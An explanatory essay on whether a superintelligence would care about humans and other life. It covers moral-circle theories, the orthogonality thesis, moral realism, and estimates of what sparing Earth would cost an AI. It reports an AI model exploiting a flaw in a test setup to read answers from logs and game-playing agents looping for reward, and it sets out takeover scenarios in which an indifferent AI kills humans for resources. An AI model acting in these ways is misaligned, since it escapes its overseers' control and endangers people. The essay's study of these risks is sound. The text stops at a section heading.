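# Would a superintelligence care about humans, and about the rest of the living world?

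## What it would mean for a superintelligence to care about humans

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. If people build one, it may decide a great deal about what happens on Earth, so it matters whether it would care about the people who live there. The first question is whether it would care about anyone or anything beyond itself. The second is how much it would care about humans compared with the other things it cared about.

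Whether a superintelligence would care about anyone's interests is a separate question from how much weight it would give to humans. If it gave no weight to anybody's interests, the second question would not come up. But a system that cared a great deal about life on Earth might conclude that life would do better with a tenth as many people, so showing that a superintelligence would be caring is not enough to show that humans would be safe.

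### Care, goals and the moral circle

Here, to care about someone means to have a stable disposition to give weight to their interests for their own sake, with or without any accompanying feeling. A nurse who is too tired at four in the morning to feel anything, but still gets up to turn a patient over, cares in this sense. Weeping at a film about refugees doesn't count as caring if the viewer never thinks of them again. This definition lets us ask whether a machine cares without first settling whether it is conscious.

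The words "for their own sake" matter most. Immanuel Kant thought cruelty to a dog was wrong because it might harden a person towards other humans, an example that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*. Kant's dog gets decent treatment, but nobody in the story has to care about the dog. The underlying distinction is between a final goal, which is something wanted for itself, and an instrumental goal, which is something wanted only as a means to something else. Suppose a superintelligence keeps people healthy because people maintain its power stations. Human health is then an instrumental goal, and it lasts until robots can do the maintenance. If human health is one of the system's final goals, the arrival of the robots changes nothing. (Whether high intelligence favours some final goals over others is a separate dispute; the orthogonality thesis is the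 claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.)

The moral circle is the set of beings or things whose interests an agent counts for their own sake. The image goes back at least to the historian William Lecky, who wrote in 1869 that benevolent affections at first include only the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally influence how people treat animals. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that the circle should grow to include most animals. Historians and psychologists still disagree about whether it has grown as steadily as these accounts suggest. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes the circle as an invisible boundary, where those inside can expect more care than those outside.

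In almost all of this writing, humans decide which other beings matter morally. People today mostly exclude AI systems, though they express some concern for them. A superintelligence could instead be the one deciding whether humans matter.

### Where the line might run

Philosophers have defended several ways of drawing the line around what matters for its own sake, and Spelman (2022), in *Theories of Moral Considerability*, gives an example or two of each. Anthropocentrism is the view that only humans, or humans above all, matter for their own sake. It protects a newborn baby, who cannot yet reason, simply because the baby is human. Sentientism is the view that all beings that can feel, and only those beings, matter for their own sake. It protects a stray dog that nobody owns or loves from a passer-by who wants to kick it.

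Biocentrism goes further and counts every living thing, whether or not it can feel. Many people think it would be wrong for the last person on Earth to chop down the last redwood for fun, and a biocentrist can explain that it is wrong because it is bad for the tree. But biocentrism also implies that weeding a flower bed needs a justification. Ecocentrism is the view that ecosystems, species or the biosphere matter for their own sake, as wholes. An ecocentrist values a wolf pack or an aspen grove for what it contributes to the larger system. On this view, Australians would have been justified in exterminating the European rabbits that settlers brought in 1859, because the rabbits threatened the local ecosystem.

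Spelman also discusses ratiocentrism, the view that rational beings matter because they act on reasons. This view already makes it hard to explain why infants and people with severe mental disabilities matter, and a superintelligence that set the threshold for rationality near its own level could conclude that no human matters.

Anthropocentrism would also be a different attitude in a machine than it is in a human. Humans who put humans first are favouring their own kind, which critics such as Singer call speciesism, by analogy with racism. A machine with the same priority would be favouring another kind, so the machine equivalent of the ordinary human attitude is to put machines first. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, lists putting machines first among the principles a superintelligence might hold, and has high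 confidence in it.

### Membership, priority and protection

Including a being in the moral circle does not by itself settle how it should be treated. As Spelman points out, someone convinced that animals matter still does not know whether eating meat is wrong until they know whether animals have rights or how to weigh animals' interests against everything else that counts. Membership means only that a being's interests get some weight for its own sake. Priority means that they get more weight than the interests of other members. Protection is a rule rather than a weight, and it forbids certain treatment of the being even when the total of everyone's interests would favour it.

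Utilitarians judge an action by the overall balance of satisfaction over frustration it brings about, and they give moral consideration to every creature that can suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the case of whale-hunting. Even after counting the whale's suffering fairly, a utilitarian might still judge the hunt right if enough people got enough satisfaction from it.

A superintelligence that cares equally about all sentient beings could kill humans to benefit other animals. Suppose it could flood a valley where a thousand people live to make a habitat for a million animals. The flood would kill the people, who would lose 100 units of well-being each, or 100,000 in total, while the animals would gain one unit each, or a million in total. Because the system counts everyone's interests equally, it would flood the valley. It would do the same if a human unit counted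 five times as much as an animal unit, since the people's loss would then come to 500,000. A weight above ten would save them, but if the habitat could hold ten million animals, the weight would have to be above a hundred. A rule against killing people for the benefit of others would save them regardless of the number of animals.

Philosophers who believe in such rules often speak of full moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, the core of this status is a very strong presumption against interfering with a being by destroying it, experimenting on it, or directly causing it to suffer. One may not kill a being with full status even to save several others like it. Most people think that all human adults and infants have this status and that rabbits do not.

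The presumption has limits that matter for a superintelligence. It can give way when the lives of a very large number of others are at stake, although there is still reason for deep regret. A doctor or a police officer almost never faces that exception, but a system making decisions for a whole planet might face it every week. The presumption is also much stronger against interference than in favor of help, so a superintelligence that would never kill a human might still decline to rescue one. Nor does it rule out paternalism, since adults decide when a seven-year-old goes to bed even though she has full moral status.

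### What would probably happen to people

The table sets out four simple cases. The outcomes are guesses based on what each kind of concern would allow a very powerful system to do.

| What the system cares about | What would probably happen to people | What their fate would turn on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody but itself | They lose whenever they are in the way, and may well die out | Whether sparing them is cheap, useful or prudent |
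| Humans only | They survive and live comfortably, perhaps under close management | Which humans get a hearing, and how much freedom the system thinks is good for them |
| All sentient beings | They escape pointless harm but have to give up a good deal for animals; in a bad case they go the way of the valley | Whether they have priority or protection on top of membership |
| Living wholes | The species probably survives in smaller numbers, and individuals are expendable | Whether any rule shields individuals from the good of the whole |

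If a superintelligence cared only about humans, they would probably survive, and other species would last as long as people needed them or liked having them around. But people often want conflicting things. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which discusses how AI might serve human flourishing, warns that values emerging inside AI models will by default serve the preferences that are easiest to read or have the most money behind them. A system that cared about humans in this uneven way could still treat most of them badly.

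A superintelligence that cared about all sentient beings would almost certainly impose some losses on humans. Sentientism makes industrial animal farming and the use of animals in medical research look deeply problematic, so such a system would probably shut down much of both. Most people would survive that, but the fact that the system also cares about humans does not settle whether they would survive everything else it might want to do for animals.

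The view in the last row has a precedent in environmental philosophy. In 1980 J. Baird Callicott defended a version of ecocentrism in which only the community of living things has value of its own, and individuals are worth what they contribute to it. On this view, we ought to cull white-tailed deer if that protects the community, and because humans belong to the same community, consistency requires treating them the same way. Critics took this as a refutation, and Callicott later revised the theory so that duties to human communities generally come first, which amounts to giving humans priority. A superintelligence that adopted the 1980 theory without the revision would be frightening to live under, because it would think it right to kill people if that protected the community.

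The table has no row for biocentrism because its implications for humans depend so much on the version. If every organism has equal worth, a person matters as much as a weed does, and it is hard to say how a powerful system would act on that view. If worth comes in degrees, with persons near the top, people would do much better.

The pessimistic forecast for a system that cares only about itself rests on the argument that most of the goals a system could have leave no place for humans, and that a capable enough system will push aside whatever does not fit. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, collected arguments about AI risk from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series with many scientists and technologists. They found this argument in 14 separate chains of reasoning from 12 speakers, more than any other pessimistic argument about existential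 risk. Three guests drew a hopeful conclusion from indifference instead. They argued that advanced AIs may be fascinated by human life for a while, then lose interest and turn to one another, which would leave people in peace.

### Protector or successor

The same study shows how people who argue about this in public come to disagree. Koçak and her colleagues used several language models to break down what guests said on one podcast, in episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026, and to sort each speaker's premises into facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of premises and accepted 196 without reservation. Because the sample includes only that podcast's guests, it is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

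On existential risk, the researchers paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the root of each disagreement. About 40 per cent of the disagreements stemmed from claims about causes, about 26 per cent from forecasts, and only 11 per cent from values. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually the technology will arrive and whether anyone could recover from its failures.

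One group of arguments concerns whether advanced AI would protect humanity or succeed it. The split is nearly even, with 20 optimistic chains and 16 pessimistic ones. The most common optimistic argument is that a superintelligence would deal with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other threats to humanity's survival. The most common pessimistic argument is that AI would make humans obsolete and take over as the dominant species.

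Four of the optimistic chains include the claim that machines can carry life from Earth, and something of the human legacy, into space even if biological humans die. Two of the pessimistic chains contain much the same forecast, that machines will outlast biological humans and the long-term future belongs to them. So at least some of these speakers expect roughly the same future but disagree about whether to welcome it. Values may be a small part of the wider disagreement over existential risk, but they matter a good deal here. A listener who hears that somebody is "optimistic about AI" should probably ask whether the future that person welcomes includes humans.

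### What there is to go on

We have no superintelligence to study, so all the evidence is indirect. Van Belle found very little earlier work on how a superintelligence might regard humans, but he did find analogies to the relations between parents and children, humans and animals, humans and imagined aliens, and ordinary and biologically enhanced people. From these he drew up eight principles that a superintelligence might hold and rated his confidence in each. He has high confidence that it would see reason to treat weaker beings as it hopes a still more powerful successor will treat it. He has low confidence that greater sentience brings better morals, or that a machine would feel it owed anything to its makers. He acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports the list and that the ratings are subjective.

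Other approaches give firmer answers to narrower questions. Philosophical argument can show what follows from a claim about intelligence and goals, but the claim itself still has to be established. Calculations of resources and strategy can show when sparing humans would benefit the system, provided its situation resembles the one modelled. Ethical theory can trace what a given kind of concern would demand, but not whether a machine would have it. The record of how humans treat weaker beings is evidence about what one powerful species has done, though that species was shaped by evolution rather than trained to be considerate.

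Existing AI systems provide the only evidence that comes from machines. Researchers can ask them about humans, animals and nature, then give them choices and check whether the choices match their answers. They can also train a model to show concern in one setting and test whether it shows concern in another. But the people running these experiments can still retrain the model or switch it off, and nobody knows how far a disposition observed under those conditions would persist in a system that no one could correct.

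## Does greater intelligence bring moral concern?

Many people assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also have a good character. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe this as an unspoken assumption about AI. It has some basis, since intelligent people usually reason better than others about most subjects, and that may include ethics. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, mentions the observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, but he argues that a superintelligence could still have terrible goals.

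To turn this hope into an argument, one needs four premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would find out what they are.
3. Knowing them would move it to act on them.
4. They require concern for humans.

If any of these claims is false, the argument fails, although a superintelligence might still care about people for some other reason, such as the way its makers trained it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls all the claims except the one about humans the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and he doubts that they are all true.

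### The orthogonality thesis

The usual reason for doubting the argument is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A very intelligent mind could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to maximize the number of paperclips. Bostrom allows minor exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

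Bostrom draws support from David Hume, who thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still pursue a goal such as counting grains of sand. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume, though. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine could have stronger desires that override them, or become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so unlike us that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire.

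The thesis can hold even if moral truths exist and everyone who fully understands them wants to act on them. A machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to fully understand them. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Perhaps he is irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner, and his planning would make him dangerous if he ran the world.

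*The domain of orthogonality* argues, in reply to Bostrom, that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, a large part of his graph is empty, because no mind could be both very intelligent and indifferent to morality. This depends on whether grasping moral truths is part of intelligence. If it is, the very intelligent paperclip maximiser cannot exist. But a machine with a moral blind spot could still plan just as well, and people would have as much reason to fear it, even if philosophers didn't call it very intelligent.

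The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, and it implies very little about which ones people will build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets it as the claim that being very good at reasoning about means and ends doesn't ensure that a system has human welfare or the moral good among its final goals. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower version, in which humans who can build human-level AI can give it an extremely broad range of goals, and the same is true of any superintelligence they build directly or indirectly. One can accept all of this and still think that superintelligences will probably be kind.

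*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws its test cases from science fiction, argues that data from current systems appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis, because systems seem to acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence. Such data are at most evidence about what is likely, not about what is possible. The models also learned from human writing, so their common sense may have come from that writing rather than from their intelligence.

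### Are there moral truths, and would a machine find them?

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 26 per cent leaned the other way. Dung, who reports the figures, adds that scepticism about moral knowledge plays only a minor role in current debates. The survey isn't much evidence about the nature of morality, but it shows that nobody should dismiss moral truth out of hand.

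If there are moral truths, and humans can find some of them, it would be odd if a superintelligence could not. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points to research showing that language models already have a high degree of moral understanding, and uses this to question stories in which a superintelligence ruins the world by misreading a crude instruction. That is a fair objection to those stories, but the models have learned what humans think about right and wrong. If humans are badly mistaken about ethics, a machine could predict our moral opinions perfectly without having found the truth, though it would still know what we would object to.

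One can also argue for moral progress without assuming moral truths of this kind. Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, finds it mysterious that anything could give us reasons to act that don't depend on what any living creature wants. He still expects reason to widen moral concern, and compares reasoning to an escalator that leads upward and out of sight. The people who first cut notches in sticks to keep count had no idea that the logic of counting would lead to square roots and irrational numbers.

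Singer thinks ethics developed in a similar way. A woman might claim that she may take the nuts other people have gathered, but that nobody may take hers. When the others ask why, "Because it benefits me" won't persuade them, so she has to offer a reason the whole group could accept, perhaps that the best warriors deserve more nuts. That reason then applies to her too, so if her fighting skills decline, her share shrinks. Once people argue like this inside the tribe, it becomes hard to explain why the same reasoning shouldn't extend to outsiders. Someone who follows it all the way sees their own interests as one set among many, no more important than the similar interests of others. Singer expects the standards of rational, social beings in any galaxy to tend in this direction, though he allows that the constraints on this tendency could be much stronger elsewhere than they are here.

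That prediction depends on the reasoner being social. The woman has to justify herself because she needs her neighbours' agreement, and a superintelligence that could take all the nuts would not need anyone's. Singer can answer that reasoning carries people further than their original purposes required, as it plainly does in mathematics. But mathematical reasoning changes only what people believe. A machine could follow ethical reasoning to its conclusion, agree that from an impartial point of view its paperclips matter no more than a child's life, and still decline to adopt that point of view.

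### From knowing to caring

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) summarise Immanuel Kant's view as the claim that greater rationality brings both better insight into what is moral and a stronger motive to do it. If this is right, machines would become more moral as they became more rational, and we might expect a superintelligence to be more moral than any human.

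Kant's view gives reason to expect a safe machine only if the intelligence that engineers build comes with the rationality he had in mind. That rationality may already include morality, in which case a machine could be extremely intelligent without being rational in his sense. A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) adds that even if all rational agents would converge on the same values, this applies only to agents with conscious goals and plans, and a machine might be very good at achieving results without having either.

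Some philosophers who are not Kantians also defend the link between judging and wanting. Moral internalism, in its strong form, is the view that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. In the 2020 survey, 41 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45 per cent towards externalism, which denies the link. If opinions on realism and internalism were independent, only about 27 per cent would be both realists and internalists. The real share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists.

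Dung argues that even the strong form of internalism would not protect anyone. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives sound ethical advice, but feels no pull to do what she says people ought to do. Internalists usually accept that such people can exist, but deny that the professor's judgements are genuine moral judgements, because she is using the word "ought" in inverted commas. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips, internalism would imply only that the announcement was insincere.

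This seems right, and it means there is a trade-off in the hopeful argument. Internalists guarantee that moral knowledge motivates by defining it as knowledge that motivates. But on that definition, it is no longer obvious that a superintelligence would have moral knowledge, even if it could write any number of ethics papers. Strengthening the premise that a superintelligence would know moral truths tends to weaken the premise that knowing them would motivate it, and vice versa.

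Many internalists hold only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh this motivation. A superintelligence might not be normal in the relevant way, or its moral judgements might motivate it too weakly to change what it does.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon reduce the usual case for AI as a threat to human existence to two claims: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They are willing to accept both claims, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They think a machine would need general intelligence, the broad human kind and more of it, to get out of human control. The intelligence that can go with any goal is instrumental, a skill at reaching whatever goal the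 system has. If the word means different things in the two claims, it doesn't follow from them that AI threatens human existence.

Müller and Cannon imagine a program called AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the system that plays the board game Go. A program that knew only the board would threaten nobody. To become dangerous, it has to think beyond the game and realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. People who warn about AI readily imagine it having these thoughts, but never imagine it thinking, "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon find this arbitrary. They argue that a machine able to think beyond the game well enough to plot against humanity should also be able to ask whether winning at Go is worth it.

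Häggström replies that the machine can question its goal, but the only standard it has for answering is that same goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which in most situations means staying as it is. It would convert, however, if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and promised it a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return. Dung also distinguishes between being able to revise a goal and having a motive to do so.

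Human beings are the best evidence for the other side, because we reflect on our goals, change them, and act on the new ones. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that winning isn't the point and let the child win. Häggström answers that humans are flexible partly because we are confused about what we ultimately want, and that the paperclip maximiser has no such confusion. Dung suggests comparing a machine's final goal with basic human drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for that reply, since they choose to act against their drive for food.

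So the critics are right about human intelligence, and the defenders are right about a machine with a single clear final goal. Häggström admits that his position is somewhat circular, since the possibility of stable final goals is part of the theory he is defending. He also describes a picture, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine's goal moves through the space of possible goals as the machine reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal could come to rest at most points in that space. If there are moral truths that every intelligent mind finds and obeys, it will always end up in the same place. There might also be an intermediate number of resting places, in which case the machine's starting goal would matter a great deal.

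### Goals that a machine would have to learn

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show that a machine with unclear goals would reason its way to ethics. He points out that even "maximise paperclips" is unclear, because it doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a world with no paper left to clip. No programmer could settle all such questions in advance, he argues, so a superintelligence with a goal of any complexity would have to learn what its goal was.

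Hume's argument seems to make it hard for an agent to learn that a final goal is mistaken. The agent would need a standard to judge the goal against, and that standard would then seem to have been its real final goal. Petersen suggests that the standard could be coherence, meaning how well all the agent's beliefs and desires fit together. He thinks coherence has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal itself. This would explain how Ebenezer Scrooge could learn to value company over money, rather than merely changing his tastes.

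Coherence alone won't produce ethics. Some Kantians think it does, but Petersen takes seriously the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. Petersen therefore adds that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. If he books a painful operation for Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, he will need to hire thugs to drag him there, because when Tuesday comes he will care. For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor, so a coherent machine will treat its successors' goals as continuous with its own.

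Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the machine's predecessors, who include its human designers. What the designers wanted is relevant to what the machine should want, and they presumably wanted paperclips that somebody could use. Their goals also have no sharp boundary with other people's goals. The machine ends up looking for coherence among the goals of all creatures, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

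The argument is ingenious, but he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent. He concedes that it fails for a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify in advance, such as making as many copies as possible of one exactly described piece of wire. The backward step also looks weak. People understand that sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, and they use contraception anyway. A machine could likewise understand where its goals came from without being guided by its makers' intentions.

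The word "learn" is also ambiguous, because a machine could learn its goals through training or by reasoning about what they should be. Petersen was right that nobody would write out a complex goal by hand. As Sekatskaya (2026) explains in *Against Coercion*, engineers today write the algorithms that train a model, but not the concepts and rules it ends up with. But training can change a model's goals without the model ever reasoning about them, and Petersen's route to ethics requires the machine to do that reasoning itself.

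Dung sees current training methods as evidence for the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, designers choose a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as it can, and almost any reward works. Some systems that play video games have become very good at collecting points indefinitely by moving in circles. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks from any reward. If only certain rewards can produce such broad ability, having that ability would somewhat limit the goals a system could have.

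*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and rejects the separation of intelligence from values as unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with an organism's needs, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence in nature ever comes without values, but it gives no reason to expect those values to be kind. Wolves, for example, are intelligent and have values, but those values don't stop them from killing deer.

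### Care as the driver of intelligence

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), by Thomas Doctor, Olaf Witkowski, the biologist Michael Levin and colleagues, makes the more radical proposal that care is part of what intelligence is. It starts from the idea that every agent has a "cognitive light cone", the region of space and time that its goals can cover. A bacterium's goals cover the sugar around it for the next few moments, a dog's might cover the house and the afternoon, and a person's can cover the future of her country after her death. An agent is under stress when things inside this region don't match its goals, and care is its drive to put them right. In this view, the wider the range of things an agent can care about, the more intelligent it is.

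The Buddhist part of the proposal concerns how wide that range could become. A bodhisattva vows to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient beings, a goal with no outer limit. Doctor and his colleagues treat the vow as a practical design principle for advancing intelligence in both machines and humans.

The claim that more intelligent agents have larger goals looks mostly like a definition of intelligence, not a finding about it. If we measure an agent's intelligence by the size of its goals, the claim must be true, and no experiment could show otherwise. A Go program that beats every human alive would then count as fairly unintelligent, because its goal is so small. People can define the word that way, but the program would still win, and a superintelligence is worrying because of how much it could win at.

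One empirical claim is that agents with wider goals become better at solving problems because they run into more problems. Researchers could test this by measuring problem-solving separately from the range of goals and checking whether they rise together. Even if they did, the wider goals would not necessarily include human welfare. Care in this sense is broader than concern for another's interests, since even a bacterium "cares" about sugar. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser wants paperclips everywhere it could ever reach, so by this measure it cares on a larger scale than any human. A bodhisattva's goals differ from the maximiser's in their content. If designers need to adopt the bodhisattva vow as a principle, a machine presumably won't acquire it just by becoming more intelligent.

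### Would the moral truth favour humans?

Even if a superintelligence discovered the moral truth and acted on it, people would be safe only if that truth protected them. Those who discuss this argument often say very little about whether it would. Sekatskaya uses "natural alignment" for the case where an AI comes to agree with us because it has discovered the same moral values. She thinks this is possible, though not if people use those values to suppress the AI's autonomy. But the word "same" presupposes that an AI would discover the values humans already hold.

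Müller and Cannon say in passing that there are some arguments for the view that human extinction is ethically the best outcome, and that these might convince a superintelligent being. They don't advocate the view, and they suggest that the being might not need to harm anyone. Their main response is that calling extinction a "risk" would then no longer be in the spirit of the discussion. Dung says in a footnote that if humanity's extinction is morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Even if these responses are right, they don't answer whether humans would survive.

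Häggström takes the problem more seriously, using a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the version that counts only pleasure and pain. A superintelligence that obeyed it would have strong reasons to convert as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the machine would kill us all and use the material. Every premise of the hopeful argument holds in this case except the one about humans.

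More familiar moralities leave the matter open too. Singer's escalator ends in equal consideration for similar interests, which led the superintelligence in the earlier example to flood an inhabited valley for the sake of a million animals. Wood (2024), in *Superintelligence and ethics*, imagines an anthropologist living with a tribe that sacrifices children every spring. When the elders ask for her own son, she judges their moral code rather than deferring to it. A superintelligence might judge humans in the same way, because they praise respect for conscious life but make an exception for the animals they eat. As its moral reasoning improved, we would have less reason to expect it to agree with us.

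One could try to fill the gap by arguing that the true morality includes a firm rule against killing people for the benefit of others. But showing that a particular morality is true is harder than showing that some morality is true, and realists disagree about which one is.

Van Belle takes the opposite approach to the question with eight principles, for which he admits there is no empirical evidence. The table gives his confidence in each principle and, in the middle column, what that principle might mean for people.

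| Candidate principle | What it could mean for humans | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Treat weaker beings as one hopes a stronger successor will treat oneself | Some restraint in dealing with them | High |
| Increasing morality: more sentient beings are more moral | Compassion, fairness and care for weaker species | Low |
| More sentient beings draw finer moral distinctions | Separate judgement of individuals and of humanity | High |
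| Moral views vary more widely among higher beings | Some machines far kinder than people, others far crueller | High |
| Preserve a diversity of species, in case something valuable is lost | Survival as a kind worth keeping | High |
| Protect beings whose sentience is low or uncertain | Protection from unnecessary suffering | High |
| Favour one's own offspring, parents or family | Special treatment for the species that built it | Low |
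| Give fewer rights and resources to less sentient species | Human needs come after the machines' own | High |

Van Belle gives the principle of "increasing morality" a low rating, partly because power corrupts and partly because a machine could become very powerful without becoming more conscious. Even a high rating would not show that greater intelligence brings moral concern, because the principle ties morality to sentience, and he explicitly does not assume that intelligence, sentience and morality rise together. He is more confident that a superintelligence would draw fine moral distinctions, but that ability does not guarantee kindness, since a skilled bully has it too. The principle of preserving diverse species sounds safer for humanity, though keeping a few thousand people alive might be enough to satisfy it.

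## How little concern would be enough for humans to survive

Even if intelligence alone doesn't make a machine care about humans, a superintelligence might care about them slightly, perhaps through an accident of training. AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether that would save anyone. Some think sparing humanity would take so few of a superintelligence's resources that the faintest concern would be enough. Others think even faint concern is unlikely, and that the most likely kinds would not keep actual people alive.

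### What an indifferent system would do

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans or any other sentient life. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. His imagined system doesn't want to hurt anyone, but it wants energy and materials for its own project, and the biosphere contains plenty of both. He recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Extra energy early on would let the system launch its space probes sooner, and so reach galaxies that later probes would miss because the universe is expanding.

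The Sun has far more energy than the biosphere, but an indifferent system could take both. Harvesting the biosphere would be worthwhile as long as it yielded more energy than it used. Taking only the Sun's energy would still kill people. If the system built a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's whole output, Earth would freeze.

Soares adds that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring everyone. This reason looks weaker than the others. As a commenter on his post points out, guarding each person with several superintelligences would use little energy by the system's standards.

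All this assumes that the system wants as much energy as it can get. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that commercial pressure leads to such systems. He says that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also describes a security test of OpenAI's o1-preview model, in which the program it had to break into failed to start because of a bug. The model found a second flaw in the test set-up, used it to start the program, and read the answer from the logs. He argues that training a system to solve hard problems tends to make it this persistent. Even a lazy superintelligence might build a tireless successor to save itself work.

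### The price of a little sunlight

Yudkowsky was answering people who say the solar system is so big that superintelligences would leave Earth alone. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area πR<sup>2</sup>, where R is its radius, while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd<sup>2</sup>, where d is the distance to the Sun. With R at 6,400 kilometres and d at 150 million, the ratio is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would lose that share of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight.

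The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could afford to give a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect that he will. Yudkowsky explains that the comparison shows only that a powerful agent won't give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it doesn't share.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had already drawn a more hopeful conclusion from similar numbers in a comment on Soares's post. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano notes that people would spend far more on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't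 exist.

One can work out how strong the preference has to be. Suppose a system gives weight w to human survival and 1 − w to everything else it wants, and measures each on a scale from 0 to 1. If sparing Earth costs a share c of its resources, and everything else suffers in proportion, its total score is:

- w + (1 − w)(1 − c) if it spares Earth
- 1 − w if it doesn't

The first score is higher when w/(1 − w) is greater than c. For sunlight, this means w must be more than about one part in 2.2 billion, so a weight of one in a million would be about 2,200 times what is needed.

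The main sacrifice in keeping humans alive may be delay rather than lost sunlight. Christiano thinks it more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck Earth's climate, so keeping the planet livable would mean delaying that growth, probably by closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research reaches a similar view in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). The table combines his estimates of how much an AI would lose by delaying with Yudkowsky's figures for sunlight and human metabolism.

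| What people would keep | What it would cost the system |
|---|---|
| All the sunlight that now reaches Earth | About 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output |
| Power for 8 billion human bodies at 100 watts each, ignoring losses in growing food | About 1 part in 480 trillion of the Sun's output |
| A livable Earth while industry expands | Probably under 1 part in a billion of all the resources the system could ever reach |
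| Life as digital copies of their brains | Perhaps 1 part in a trillion of those resources |

The cheaper options are worse for people. A system with very little concern might boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter.

### Why the price has to be finite

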